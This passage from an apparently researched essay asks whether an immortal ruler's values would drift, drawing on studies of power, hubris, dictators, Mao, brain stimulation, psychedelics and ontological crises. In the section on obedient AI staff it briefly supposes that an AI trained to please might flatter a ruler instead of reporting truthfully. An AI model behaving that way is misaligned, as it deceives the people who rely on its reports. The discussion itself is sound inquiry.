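A ruler could lose nearly all memory of their early years and still care about the same things. Greene makes a related point in reply to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that anyone who kept the same character for long enough would run out of experiences that suited it and become bored. Greene answers that experiences feel repetitive only if people remember them. A diner who has forgotten an earlier visit to a restaurant can enjoy the same meal as if it were new. Someone whose memories slowly fade could therefore repeat experiences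 indefinitely and keep a constant character.

The same could be true of concerns. Agnes might forget learning her first prayers and still pray. As Greene points out, Lewis's own idea of mental connection covers more than memory, so forgetting alone need not break it. On Lewis's theory, someone whose beliefs, desires and character lasted for 300 years could count as one person even if their memory went back only 50 years.

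This reply shows that concerns *can* outlast memories, but not that they usually would. Forgetting could also undo improvements. Agnes stopped believing in punishment for its own sake after she read her prison records in year 40. If she had forgotten those records by year 120, nothing would have reminded her why she changed her mind. Her old belief could then have returned, which she would not have endorsed in year 40.

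### Immortality and stable values

The evidence can be used to test Hanson's claim in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. His examples were people, organisations and software, all of which change and some of which decay.

He is right about people, since Kelly's couples changed and so did the Dutch and German adults. Neither of the two models would leave a ruler's values intact for centuries, because even a stable share of 83% leaves the other 17% free to change. Immortals would therefore need something beyond a long life to keep the same foundational values, as MacAskill pictures them doing, such as a technology for fixing those values in place. But the data do not support constant upheaval either. A yearly correlation of .98 means slow change, and the correlation would take more than thirty years to fall by half.

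The comparison with organisations is weaker. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, says firms go bad because founders leave, trade secrets get lost, and arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency set in. Much of this results from staff turnover, which a single mind does not have. Arrogance and complacency are more worrying, since a single ruler could develop both.

The nearest equivalent of decay in a person is the ageing of the brain. Harris and colleagues left three people with dementia out of their analysis because dementia can alter personality, and Leijen and colleagues noticed a possible drop in the stability of values among their oldest participants. A treatment that stopped ageing should prevent both dementia and any such drop. Nobody knows whether a healthy brain would fail in some other way after storing memories for 200 years.

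Another commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that a ruler's values might change for a while and then settle. For example, someone who condemns murder but admires soldiers has to explain the difference or give up one of the views. A ruler who kept resolving such conflicts could end up with a consistent set of values and no further reason to revise it. Change slows in adulthood, which fits this idea, but settled jobs and marriages could explain the slowing equally well.

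A third objection in the same discussion is that ageless leaders would freeze their societies anyway, by blocking any progress that might remove them from power. Hanson agreed that immortality could reduce innovation and growth, but said he was disputing the idea that immortals' values never change. The two positions are compatible. Agnes could ban the same books for 300 years, at first to protect her church and later, when she no longer believed in it, to keep people obedient.

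## What unchecked power does to a ruler's values

The long studies of values followed ordinary people, most of whom have to get along with employers, neighbours and relatives. A ruler whom nobody can remove does not have to get along with anyone. Such rulers have often behaved terribly, and people usually say that power corrupted them. There are three possible explanations:

- Power *attracts* people who were already ruthless or domineering.
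- Power *reveals* what people wanted all along, because nobody can stop them any more.
- Power *changes* what people want.

A ruler's values drift only if what the ruler wants changes. Suppose Agnes Holm had craved obedience since her youth and had hidden the craving until she controlled the army. Her subjects would suffer just as much in year 120, but her values would not have drifted, and a different ruler might have spared them. If power gave her the craving, it might have done the same to a different ruler.

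The explanations predict different patterns over a career:

| | Before taking power | Soon after taking power | Decades later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power attracts | Already more ruthless than most people | Much the same | Much the same |
| Power reveals | Seems ordinary, but has wishes they can't act on | Behaviour changes fast, for better in some people and worse in others | Changes further only if more constraints disappear |
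| Power changes | Could be anyone | Much the same | Wants things the earlier self did not want |

A ruler's old wishes are harder to tell from new ones in real careers than in the table. Rivals usually disappear one at a time, so wishes the ruler already had can emerge gradually and look new.

### Who seeks power

Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, ran five studies with 1,366 participants to find out whether dishonest people gain power or power makes people dishonest. They measured dominance, the tendency to get one's way by force and pressure. In one study, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and reported the total, which determined how many raffle tickets they received. More dominant students reported higher totals, with a correlation of .26. The correlation would have been about zero if everyone had reported honestly.

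In another study, Kim and Guinote had 179 employees throw a virtual die five times. The employees needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid task. The software always gave them 12, but 63 of them claimed 14 or more. People with power at work cheated more often, and they were also more dominant. Once the researchers took dominance into account, the link between power and cheating was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that dishonesty among powerful people may come mainly from the kind of people who gain power.

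That result is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect of power fell only from .36 to .30. Holding a senior job might also make people more dominant. Kim and Guinote addressed this problem in two further studies by assigning power at random, and in one of them they measured dominance a week beforehand. Power had inconsistent effects on dishonesty in these studies, which supports their explanation better than the employee study does.

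### What power does in experiments

The largest review of research on power is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey. It combines 1,712 results from 269,534 participants. People with more power felt better, paid more attention to rewards and acted with less restraint. The change in feelings explained most of the change in behaviour.

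In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever is already there. The research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, reckless decisions and sexual harassment. One would expect this mixture if power mainly reveals what people are already like. Research by Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024) also fits, since power could make people cheat more or less depending on what they were already thinking about cheating.

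Zhu, He and Sun (2024) found no significant overall effect of power on helping in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, which combined 106 results from 14,871 people whom experimenters had briefly made to feel powerful or powerless. This is some evidence against the idea that power makes people more selfish in general. But when other people could see what they did, powerful participants were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations, enough to put the average powerful person ahead of about 77% of the powerless. When nobody could see, they were less helpful by 0.37 standard deviations, though that result just missed statistical significance.

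It would be worrying if powerful people were kind only in front of an audience, because a ruler who controls the press can choose what the audience sees. But the finding about unseen behaviour rests on 13 results, and for five of them the published table lists an effect outside its own confidence interval, apparently because one of the two has the wrong sign. If the intervals are right, a simple average of the 13 effects is slightly positive. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) also provides evidence against that finding. In one of its studies, 150 people divided money anonymously, and those who felt more powerful gave more away.

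Some of the best-known evidence that power harms character has failed to replicate. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, participants recalled a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power more often drew an E that looked backwards to other people, which the researchers took as a sign that they were ignoring others' point of view. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the study in *Many Labs 3*, and FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) tried again with three groups in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*. They found an overall odds ratio of .85, where 1 would mean no effect, and the true figure could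 plausibly be anything from .55 to 1.33.

Other effects shrank in later tests. *When those who know do share* covers three experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information from their group. The effect was .24 in the first experiment, .14 in the second and .09 in the third and largest experiment. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 113-person experiment with 295 people. It did not find some of the original effects, and others were much smaller.

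*Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, 2017) offers the defence that recalling power affects people differently depending on how easily the memory comes to mind. That might explain some of the failures. But if the effects depend on how hard someone has to search their memory, the power in these experiments is very weak.

Feeling powerful and being powerful can also have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, analysed 154 papers and found that felt power predicted behaviour better than actual power did. Actual power made people bolder if it made them feel powerful, but otherwise it made them more restrained. A dictator who fears a coup may therefore be more cautious than one whose guards could never betray him.

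The best place to look for changes in values is the lives of people who held real power for years. A laboratory session may reveal what someone wants, but it is hardly long enough to change it.

### Hubris syndrome

In 2009 David Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a study of US presidents and UK prime ministers over the previous hundred years. They argued that some of these leaders had acquired a personality disorder in office, which they called *hubris syndrome*. As Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, explains, they listed 14 signs, nine of which overlap with recognised personality disorders. A leader needs at least three of the 14 for a diagnosis, including at least one of these five:

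- treating their own interests as identical to the nation's
- using the royal "we" or speaking of themselves in the third person
- an unshakeable belief that history or God will prove them right
- restless, reckless and impulsive behaviour
- such confidence in the morality of a plan that they ignore its cost and practicality

Owen (2011), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, names David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush among the leaders in whom he believes power caused hubris syndrome. Their symptoms appeared after they gained power, and Owen says such leaders often show no warning signs beforehand. His account of the syndrome is therefore the most direct claim that power changes people.

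To rule out illness, Owen excluded leaders with a history of depression or other psychiatric disorders. According to Hektoen International, he saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder, and he found Woodrow Wilson's record complicated by long-standing anxiety and depression.

The method has serious weaknesses. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and already knew how each career had ended, so a failed war could easily make earlier confidence look like a symptom. Selten wants psychiatrists to take the syndrome seriously, but he admits that it is hard to separate from narcissism and that leaders who have it won't agree to an examination. Researchers have looked for more objective signs in leaders' speech. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács studied the speech of Hungarian prime ministers in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (2022), and Selten counts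 their work as evidence that hubristic leaders use "we" more often relative to "I". But a prime minister may also say "we" because they are speaking for a government.

Owen says the syndrome tends to fade when a leader loses power. To him, Bush's hubris seemed to subside in retirement, while Blair seemed just as carried away three years after leaving office. If the symptoms usually fade, power may change people temporarily more than it permanently replaces their values. That would do little to help an ageless ruler's subjects, because the ruler would never retire.

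### How often dictators' motives change

Hubris is mostly about confidence and recklessness, and a leader can become reckless while pursuing the same goals. To study goals more directly, Thorsen (2020), in *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, used newspaper obituaries to classify 297 dictators by whether they mainly wanted power and wealth for themselves or wanted to realise an ideology or help their country. She put 69% in the second group. This counts against the idea that power attracts only selfish people, although one of the dictators she classed as "very ideologically motivated" was Pol Pot, whose regime killed well over a million Cambodians.

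Thorsen also recorded whether each dictator's motives seemed to change in office. She expected some to become more selfish, because rulers lose touch with how their people live. She found no substantial change in 89% of cases. About 5% (roughly 15 dictators) became more self-interested, 4% changed their ideology, a little over 1% became mentally ill, and fewer than 1% (at most two dictators) became more ideological.

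These figures are probably too low, as Thorsen says, because a short obituary may leave out a gradual change. A journalist might also describe the dictator as he was in old age and assume he had always been like that. But even if the true figures were three times as high, most dictators would have kept their basic motives for as long as they ruled.

Thorsen's distinction between motives and priorities is useful for judging any single ruler. A dictator under threat spends money and effort on survival, whatever he wants in the long run. When the threat passes, he can act on his real motives. A ruler who becomes more brutal in a crisis, or more extravagant after one, may therefore have had the same values throughout.

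### How a ruler stops hearing criticism

The usual account of how power distorts judgement has four steps:

1. Everyone near the ruler depends on them for a job, money or safety, so flattery pays better than criticism.
2. People who criticise anyway lose their posts or leave, and those who stay take note.
3. The ruler no longer hears when a policy is failing, or hears that somebody else is to blame.
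4. Apparent successes pile up, the ruler becomes surer of their own judgement, and the next critic looks like a fool or a traitor. This leads back to step 2.

Owen's examples mostly concern step 2. Louis Howe, who had advised Franklin Roosevelt since Roosevelt was a state senator, had a room in the White House and would call the president a damned fool to his face. Howe died in April 1936, and in February 1937 Roosevelt announced a plan to add six judges to the Supreme Court, which the Senate rejected by 70 votes to 20. Owen thinks Roosevelt had hubristic traits but not the syndrome, and suspects that Howe's death contributed a lot to the mistake. He also notes that Thatcher's trusted colleague William Whitelaw left her cabinet two years before her own MPs removed her. Winston Churchill still had a critic in his wife Clementine, who wrote to him in the summer of 1940 to warn that he seemed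 so contemptuous of colleagues that they would soon stop bringing him ideas.

These stories are suggestive, but Owen picked them because they fit. He did not count the leaders who lost a frank adviser and still governed sensibly. He also quotes the historian Jeff Shesol, who argues that Roosevelt's court plan was a reasoned response to judges who kept blocking his programme.

The four steps give a ruler false beliefs, which are not value drift in themselves. A ruler who wrongly thinks the harvest was good may care about hungry people as much as before. But values could also change if something the ruler wanted as a means became an end in itself. Agnes might first demand obedience so that officials will build her hospitals. If for decades everyone tells her that the hospitals exist because people obeyed, and nobody dares to mention the ones that were never built, she could come to care about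 obedience whether or not it gets anything built. No study has followed this process in a ruler, but it could plausibly produce the Agnes of year 120.

### Mao Zedong

Mao ruled China from 1949 until he died in 1976, and historians know a good deal about how he treated advice in different years. In 1956 his premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun cut growth targets they considered reckless. Mao disliked the cuts but let them stand. In 1957 he invited criticism of the Communist Party, then punished about half a million people as "rightists", including many who had offered the criticism he asked for. In early 1958 he attacked the planners for their caution two years earlier, and Zhou had to criticise himself in front of colleagues.

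The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China at speed, began that year. Selten cites it as an example of hubris and says Mao imposed it without any knowledge of farming or metallurgy. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain from villages as if the figures were true. In early 1959 Mao began to see that something was wrong and softened some policies. That July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, described his own worries in a private letter. Mao had him dismissed and started a campaign against people who shared Peng's views, and the harsher policies returned. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from 15 to 55 million.

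All four steps of the account appear here, and Mao clearly listened less in 1959 than in 1956. It is harder to show that his goals had changed. He already wanted a rapid communist transformation in 1956, when his colleagues slowed him down. He was also ruthless long before the Leap. In 1950 and 1951 he set quotas for executing "counter-revolutionaries", and officials killed about 700,000 people by the government's own count. Much of the difference between early and late Mao may therefore reflect values he already held and could act on once his colleagues stopped resisting.

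Another possible explanation is that the threats Mao faced changed. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced the dead Stalin, which gave Mao reason to fear what his own colleagues might do, and relations with Moscow then broke down. Those fears might also explain the Cultural Revolution of 1966, when he turned on the party he had built and on Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor. Illness explains less, because although Mao relied heavily on sleeping pills for years, according to his doctor's memoir, doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease only in 1974, long after the famine.

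### Obedient AI staff

Mao could dismiss Peng, but he still needed competent people. After the famine he had to let Liu, Chen Yun and others repair the economy, partly by undoing his policies. Every ruler so far has needed generals, engineers, tax collectors and farmers, and has sometimes had to listen to them.

AI staff who could do all this work and always obeyed would end that need. The ruler would not necessarily make more mistakes, because an AI with no career to protect could report the real harvest. An accurate count in 1958 might have saved millions of lives. The AI might also flatter the ruler if its training rewarded saying whatever the ruler liked to hear. But even a perfectly honest assistant could tell Agnes how to fill her prisons efficiently without asking whether she should. It would correct her factual errors but wouldn't challenge her values unless she asked it to.

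A ruler might also lose the criticism that comes from discontented subjects. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that a dictator with advanced AI could design most of the population to support the regime. Because these people would never rebel, the dictator would not need to watch or threaten them, but would also have no protests to learn from.

The British Psychological Society quotes Owen and Davidson's suggestions for preventing hubris, which include a sense of humour and a willingness to listen to advisers. A ruler with obedient AI staff would not need human advisers. Any human critics left would be there because the ruler chose to keep them, as Churchill's wife was.

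### Would an immortal emperor grow kinder?

The evidence so far covers only decades. A writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, tsvibt, has asked what would happen over thousands or millions of years if one person became "God-emperor" with an obedient AI. The writer conjectures that the emperor would gradually become good, because the better parts of human nature have effects that build up over time.

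tsvibt argues that an emperor who wants peers has a reason not to subjugate everyone. On this view, nearly everyone has a deep wish to *commune* with others, which means to understand them and be understood, to look at the same thing together, and to do things that nobody could do alone. Only a real peer can satisfy this wish, and a peer must be able to surprise you and have some say over their own future. People who commune also pick up each other's ideas and ways of thinking and pass them on, so in the long run even a few friendships would connect the emperor to everybody.

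The other argument is that kindness and cooperation need information, while it is easy to hate someone you know almost nothing about. As you learn more about a person, your capacity to love them grows, and tsvibt thinks it grows faster than your capacity to hate them. But tsvibt admits that someone who knows you very well can also work out exactly how to ruin what you care about.

In the most hopeful version of tsvibt's view, perhaps 10,000 living people, or none, would still be running a world that was bad overall after a million years in power. tsvibt does not claim to know this and is unsure even about Genghis Khan.

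Another forum writer, Thane Ruthenis, replied that the conjecture assumes the emperor will stay human and keep living among humans, and that neither is likely. A new emperor would make rash or callous decisions at the start, and some would be permanent, so any gradual improvement would come too late. The emperor might kill everyone else, hand humanity over to an automated police state and forget about it, or edit out their own social instincts.

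tsvibt agreed that something terrible might happen early, including a couple of centuries of killing, but wanted to know what would happen after that. tsvibt also doubted that most people would choose to destroy their own humanity. An AI that was properly open to correction would warn the emperor before carrying out an irreversible order that they did not understand and would have rejected if they had. Ruthenis thought an ordinary person would tell the AI to shut up, and admitted to planning the same if an AI ever questioned Ruthenis's own commitment to human flourishing.

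They also disagreed about whether the emperor's choice of company would change his values. Ruthenis accepted that people want company, but said they want only certain people, usually those who agree with them. A racist who picks only racist friends never has to understand anyone else, and such groups don't seem to grow out of their views. tsvibt expected the group to get bored. With no other races around, racism would matter less and less to their lives, and over the centuries they would come to care about mathematics, art or literature. They might eventually look again at the people they had locked away and find them interesting in the same ways as their friends. Ruthenis answered that they could deal with boredom by wiping their memories, or become steadily more extreme until they were no longer human in the relevant sense.

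AI could shrink the emperor's circle further. Ruthenis asked why the emperor would bother with difficult humans when an AI could create whole worlds of people the emperor liked better. In reply, tsvibt argued that most people would not swap someone they love for an improved copy. That is a good reason to think the emperor would keep their family, but a weaker reason to expect any interest in billions of strangers.

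Other participants disputed the argument about knowledge. One pointed out that married people know each other extremely well and often divorce bitterly. tsvibt replied that the claim was about the *capacity* for love, over far longer periods, and that nobody would put up with a stale relationship for 1,000 years. Another participant said that a psychopath who learns more about people gets better at exploiting them. The same writer thought goodness was a narrow target, so someone who already misses it would be even less likely to hit it with unlimited options. For tsvibt to be right, all human minds would have to end up kind.

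The argument about company also has a gap. A wish for peers gives the emperor a reason to have some free and equal companions, but not to free everyone, since ten friends might be enough. Some slave owners loved their own families and still kept their slaves. tsvibt fills the gap by saying that communing spreads from person to person, but it can spread only if the emperor lets his friends make friends outside the palace.

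### What evidence could help

tsvibt's conjecture allows for 200 bad years at the start, so no ruler's record so far could refute it. tsvibt accepts that the case has to rest partly on abstract reasoning, as with anything that has never happened before. But both sides also rely on claims about ordinary people, some of which researchers could test.

The German surveys described earlier, in which people mellowed with age, offer some support for tsvibt's view. However, one forum participant suggested that hormones and declining energy might explain such changes. If treatments that slow ageing ever work, researchers could check whether people who stay physically young still become gentler with experience.

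Closed groups would be a good test of the disagreement about boredom. Ruthenis gave no data for the claim that extremists who keep to themselves stay extreme. Researchers could follow isolated sects for decades. They would need to track the same individuals, because a sect can also soften when its children replace its founders. They could also check whether people who have had AI companions for years still look for human friends who argue with them.

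Selten proposes following promising young politicians before they gain power, and having experts monitor heads of government who have been in office for more than eight or ten years. Measurements from before and after would help to separate how power changes people from which people it attracts and what it reveals about them. Historians could make a similar comparison for dead rulers by giving their early and late private papers, with the dates removed, to readers who don't know what became of them. If the late papers of secure, healthy dictators showed more concern for strangers than the early ones, tsvibt's conjecture would look more plausible. Thorsen's obituaries give no sign of such a change, since they describe about 15 dictators growing more selfish and almost none growing less so.

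## Whether greater intelligence would change what a ruler wants

Secure power would probably take years to change a ruler's values, but a drug or a brain operation could do it in weeks. Ambitious rulers would have an obvious reason to try anything that might make them more intelligent, because they would be harder to outwit.

Cognitive enhancement could change a ruler's values as a side effect, because a treatment meant to improve thinking might also act on the parts of the brain that produce wants and moods. It could also change them by working as intended, if the ruler then came across ideas and arguments that changed her mind. Agnes Holm would probably regard a craving caused by a pill as drift, but she might endorse a conclusion she reached by thinking better. Medicine provides some evidence about side effects, but claims about the effects of better thinking rest mostly on argument, because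 nobody has yet made a person far more intelligent than the cleverest people who have lived.

### Drugs that create cravings

The clearest evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, behaviours that doctors call impulse-control disorders.

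*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol 2019) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of the patients who took a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never took one. Few patients avoided the drugs, so the second figure is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drugs.

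The disease does not seem to be the cause. *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018) combined 14 studies that compared 2,371 patients with 2,168 healthy people. Untreated patients had almost the same odds of a disorder as healthy people (1.03 times as high), while treatment multiplied the odds by about 2.5. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) found a similar increase, 2.4 times, in people without Parkinson's who took these drugs for pituitary tumours. This second result is less certain than it may look, because most of the studies assessed patients only once and relied on self-reports. The increase in gambling was also not statistically significant.

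It is less clear that these patients' values change. A man who gambles away his savings may still believe, when he thinks calmly, that his family matters more. But Molde and colleagues note that patients often do these things without distress, so some may not experience the craving as foreign. People who have a history of addiction or like novelty are also at higher risk, which suggests that the drugs partly strengthen existing tendencies.

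Patients tend to under-report the problem, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026). A ruler surrounded by flatterers might have nobody willing to point it out. Patients can stop taking the drug, but a ruler who relied on one to stay ahead of rivals would have a strong reason to keep taking it.

### Brain stimulation and implants

As of December 2026, no brain implant has made a healthy person markedly more intelligent. Existing implants treat illnesses or restore lost abilities. Some experimental devices let paralysed people move a cursor or communicate through a computer. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that an implant had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. The best guide to how a permanent implant might affect someone's motives is therefore a medical treatment called deep brain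 stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pacemaker. Doctors use it mainly to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease.

The electrodes usually target circuits that control movement. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, explain that the current could also affect neighboring circuits for emotion and self-restraint. Some patients have become hypersexual and others apathetic, as Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2015), researchers assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation, and relatives reported that the patients had become less inclined to think before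 acting. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) describes larger changes. Of 17 patients with stimulators, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become more anxious and easily upset. However, these patients had to remember what they were like before treatment, which for half of them had begun at least four years earlier.

Other studies found little harm. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour or independence. Six months after surgery, four of the 49 patients rated themselves much lower on at least one of the three, while 23 rated themselves much higher on at least one. Their relatives and other carers gave similar answers.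 The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from hope or better general health. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, gave a personality test to 23 patients with stimulators and 23 who took only drugs. The two groups clearly differed only in extraversion, and that difference may come from the disease, since the patients with stimulators had been ill for about twice as long.

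The dispute over whether deep brain stimulation itself changes personality will be hard to settle. Parkinson's can alter personality as it gets worse, and doctors often reduce patients' drugs after surgery, which can cause apathy. Wilt and colleagues found only one randomised trial. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) suggests that even the trials other researchers have called for may not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. It is also unclear whose account to trust, since families in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023) saw more apathy and disinhibition after surgery than patients saw in themselves.

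Most patients seem to keep their personality, but a minority change in ways that matter to them or their families. Researchers have rarely measured changes in patients' goals and values, which would matter most in a ruler. A device that greatly raised intelligence would have to affect far more of the brain than a few electrodes do. Its side effects could well be larger, but nobody knows by how much.

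### Psychedelics and beliefs about the world

A treatment could also change values indirectly, by changing beliefs. For example, if Agnes stopped believing in God, she would probably care less about her church.

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, questioned people before and after they took a psychedelic drug at a ceremony. Four weeks later, the 122 people in the main comparison had moved about a third of a standard deviation away from the view that everything is physical. The shift was still there after six months and was larger among people who had never taken psychedelics before. The researchers then asked similar questions in a clinical trial for depression. The 30 patients who received psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, shifted in the same direction, while the 29 who took an ordinary antidepressant did not.

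Other evidence is mixed. *Navigating groundlessness* (2025) cites a survey in which half of the atheists who had taken the psychedelic DMT said they were no longer atheists afterwards, but the survey relied on people's memories. A more recent study that followed people over time found little or no change in such beliefs, according to *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*. The people present may also matter, as Timmermann and colleagues found that beliefs shifted more in people who felt emotionally in tune with the rest of the group, particularly if they tended to go along with their peers. A ruler who took such a drug among priests might therefore come out with different beliefs from one who took it among physicists.

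### Goals about things that turn out not to exist

If an enhancement has no side effects and only makes Agnes think better, she might discover that something she cares about does not exist as she imagined it.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology, or picture of what the world contains and how it behaves, and the agent then adopts another. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. One example is a machine built to keep a space at a certain temperature, which its makers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so its goal would no longer have a clear meaning. The machine must translate the goal into the new ontology before it can plan again.

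De Blanc proposes a way to do this. Call the old picture O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a function U that gives every state in O₀ a score. The machine looks for a map φ that matches each state in O₁ with one or more states in O₀, and chooses the map that lets each picture predict the other's behaviour as well as possible. It then scores a new state *s* by looking up the old states that match it:

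new score of *s* = U(φ(*s*))

If *s* matches several old states, its score is their average, weighted by how well each one matches.

In de Blanc's test, a machine believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best map he found between the two corridors matches the ends with the ends and splits the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The machine therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. If it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the result would have been less clear, because the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the new second square.

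De Blanc offers his method only as a start. It works for models of the world with a finite number of states, and would take too long on large ones. He notes that people face ontological crises too, and wants researchers to find out how they resolve them. Many of these crises seem harmless. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space still put plates on it, because the object the new theory describes still does everything they wanted from a table.

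A ruler's central values might be harder to translate. For example, a ruler might want "my people" to be numerous and content, and one village in her country might have 100 citizens. Two centuries later, people can upload, copy and merge their minds. One villager makes 900 copies of herself, and two others merge into a single mind that remembers both their childhoods. The ruler now has to decide how many of her people live in the village.

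| What "my people" could mean | Number in the village | What Agnes might do |
|---|---|---|
| Every running mind that began as a citizen | 999 | Copy the most contented citizens as often as possible |
| Every distinct mind, with all the Martas counting as one | 99 | Discourage mergers and ignore copies |
| Every citizen who was there before the copying began | 100 | Look after the original citizens and let anyone delete a copy |

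Before the copying began, all three meanings gave the same number, so Agnes never had to choose between them. Her choice now could decide whether 900 Martas live. De Blanc's method might treat the merged mind as half Tomas and half Ilse, but it selects the map that gives the best predictions, and Agnes may care about something other than prediction.

Such a choice is hard to classify as drift or endorsed change, because Agnes in year 1 might have had no opinion about it, even if she had been fully informed. She would have been thinking of the people she saw at church on Sundays, none of whom had ever been copied.

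### Arguments that evolution undermines morality

A more intelligent ruler would also understand more arguments, including some directly against her values. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, people hold their moral beliefs because natural selection favoured those beliefs, and this gives no reason to think they are true.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats evolution like the pill:

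1. Natural selection strongly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. So those values are unjustified.

Some versions attack only certain values. Dale and Saad cite philosophers who have used them against selfishness, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and favouring one's own species. Sharon Street and Joyce direct theirs at morality as a whole.

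Agnes might have given up her belief in punishment for its own sake this way, without reading her prison records. But the same reasoning applies to her love for her children, since parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not children really matter. It also applies to her preference for human beings over other things she could fill the world with, and that preference protects her subjects. A ruler who accepted every argument of this kind could lose her restraint along with her cruelty.

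She might also lose neither. The arguments are about justification, so Agnes could understand why evolution made her love her children and still love them. Philosophers disagree about whether the arguments work, and some object that they would undermine too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad add that when an argument attacks a very large share of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to doubt the argument than to give up the beliefs. A sensible ruler would therefore be more likely to drop a few values than all of them at once, though the losses could add up over several centuries.

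Dale and Saad also point out that an AI system could change its values because of an unsound debunking argument. A person could too. A more intelligent ruler would be better at spotting mistakes, but would also have access to far more sophisticated arguments that might contain them.

### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Human values might become unreliable even if nobody argues against them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on cases unlike those they were trained on. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development could not keep up and their moral judgments became more or less random. It could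 also offer them things that parts of their minds can't resist, such as games far more addictive than today's.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, discusses a related idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, that rival moral systems mostly agree in everyday life but lead to very different outcomes when taken to extremes. Believers in maximising happiness, in obeying God and in following strict rules all think it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor, because people developed all three systems to fit the same familiar cases. Alexander jokes that, at the extreme, one system would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while another would have everyone singing hymns for ever in giant cubes made of semiprecious stones. He compares the systems to train lines that share a track through a city centre and then end in towns far apart.

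Agnes may find the same thing in her own mind. In year 1 she gives money to an orphanage because it makes the children happy, because her church tells her to and because people admire her for it. She doesn't need to know which reason matters most, since all three lead her to give. Once she can redesign a planet, she would design a different one for each reason. Her values might then look new to everyone, including her, even though she had held them all from the start.

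Human values have already survived some large changes. People now live in cities of ten million and use contraception, neither of which existed when human nature evolved, and they still love their friends and children. But many also eat far more sugar than is good for them, because the taste for sweetness that once helped people find ripe fruit is a poor guide in a supermarket. Past changes also happened over generations, and people could copy neighbours who coped well, while a ruler who became a hundred times more intelligent in a year would have nobody to copy.

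### Whether enhancement hides or reveals what people care about

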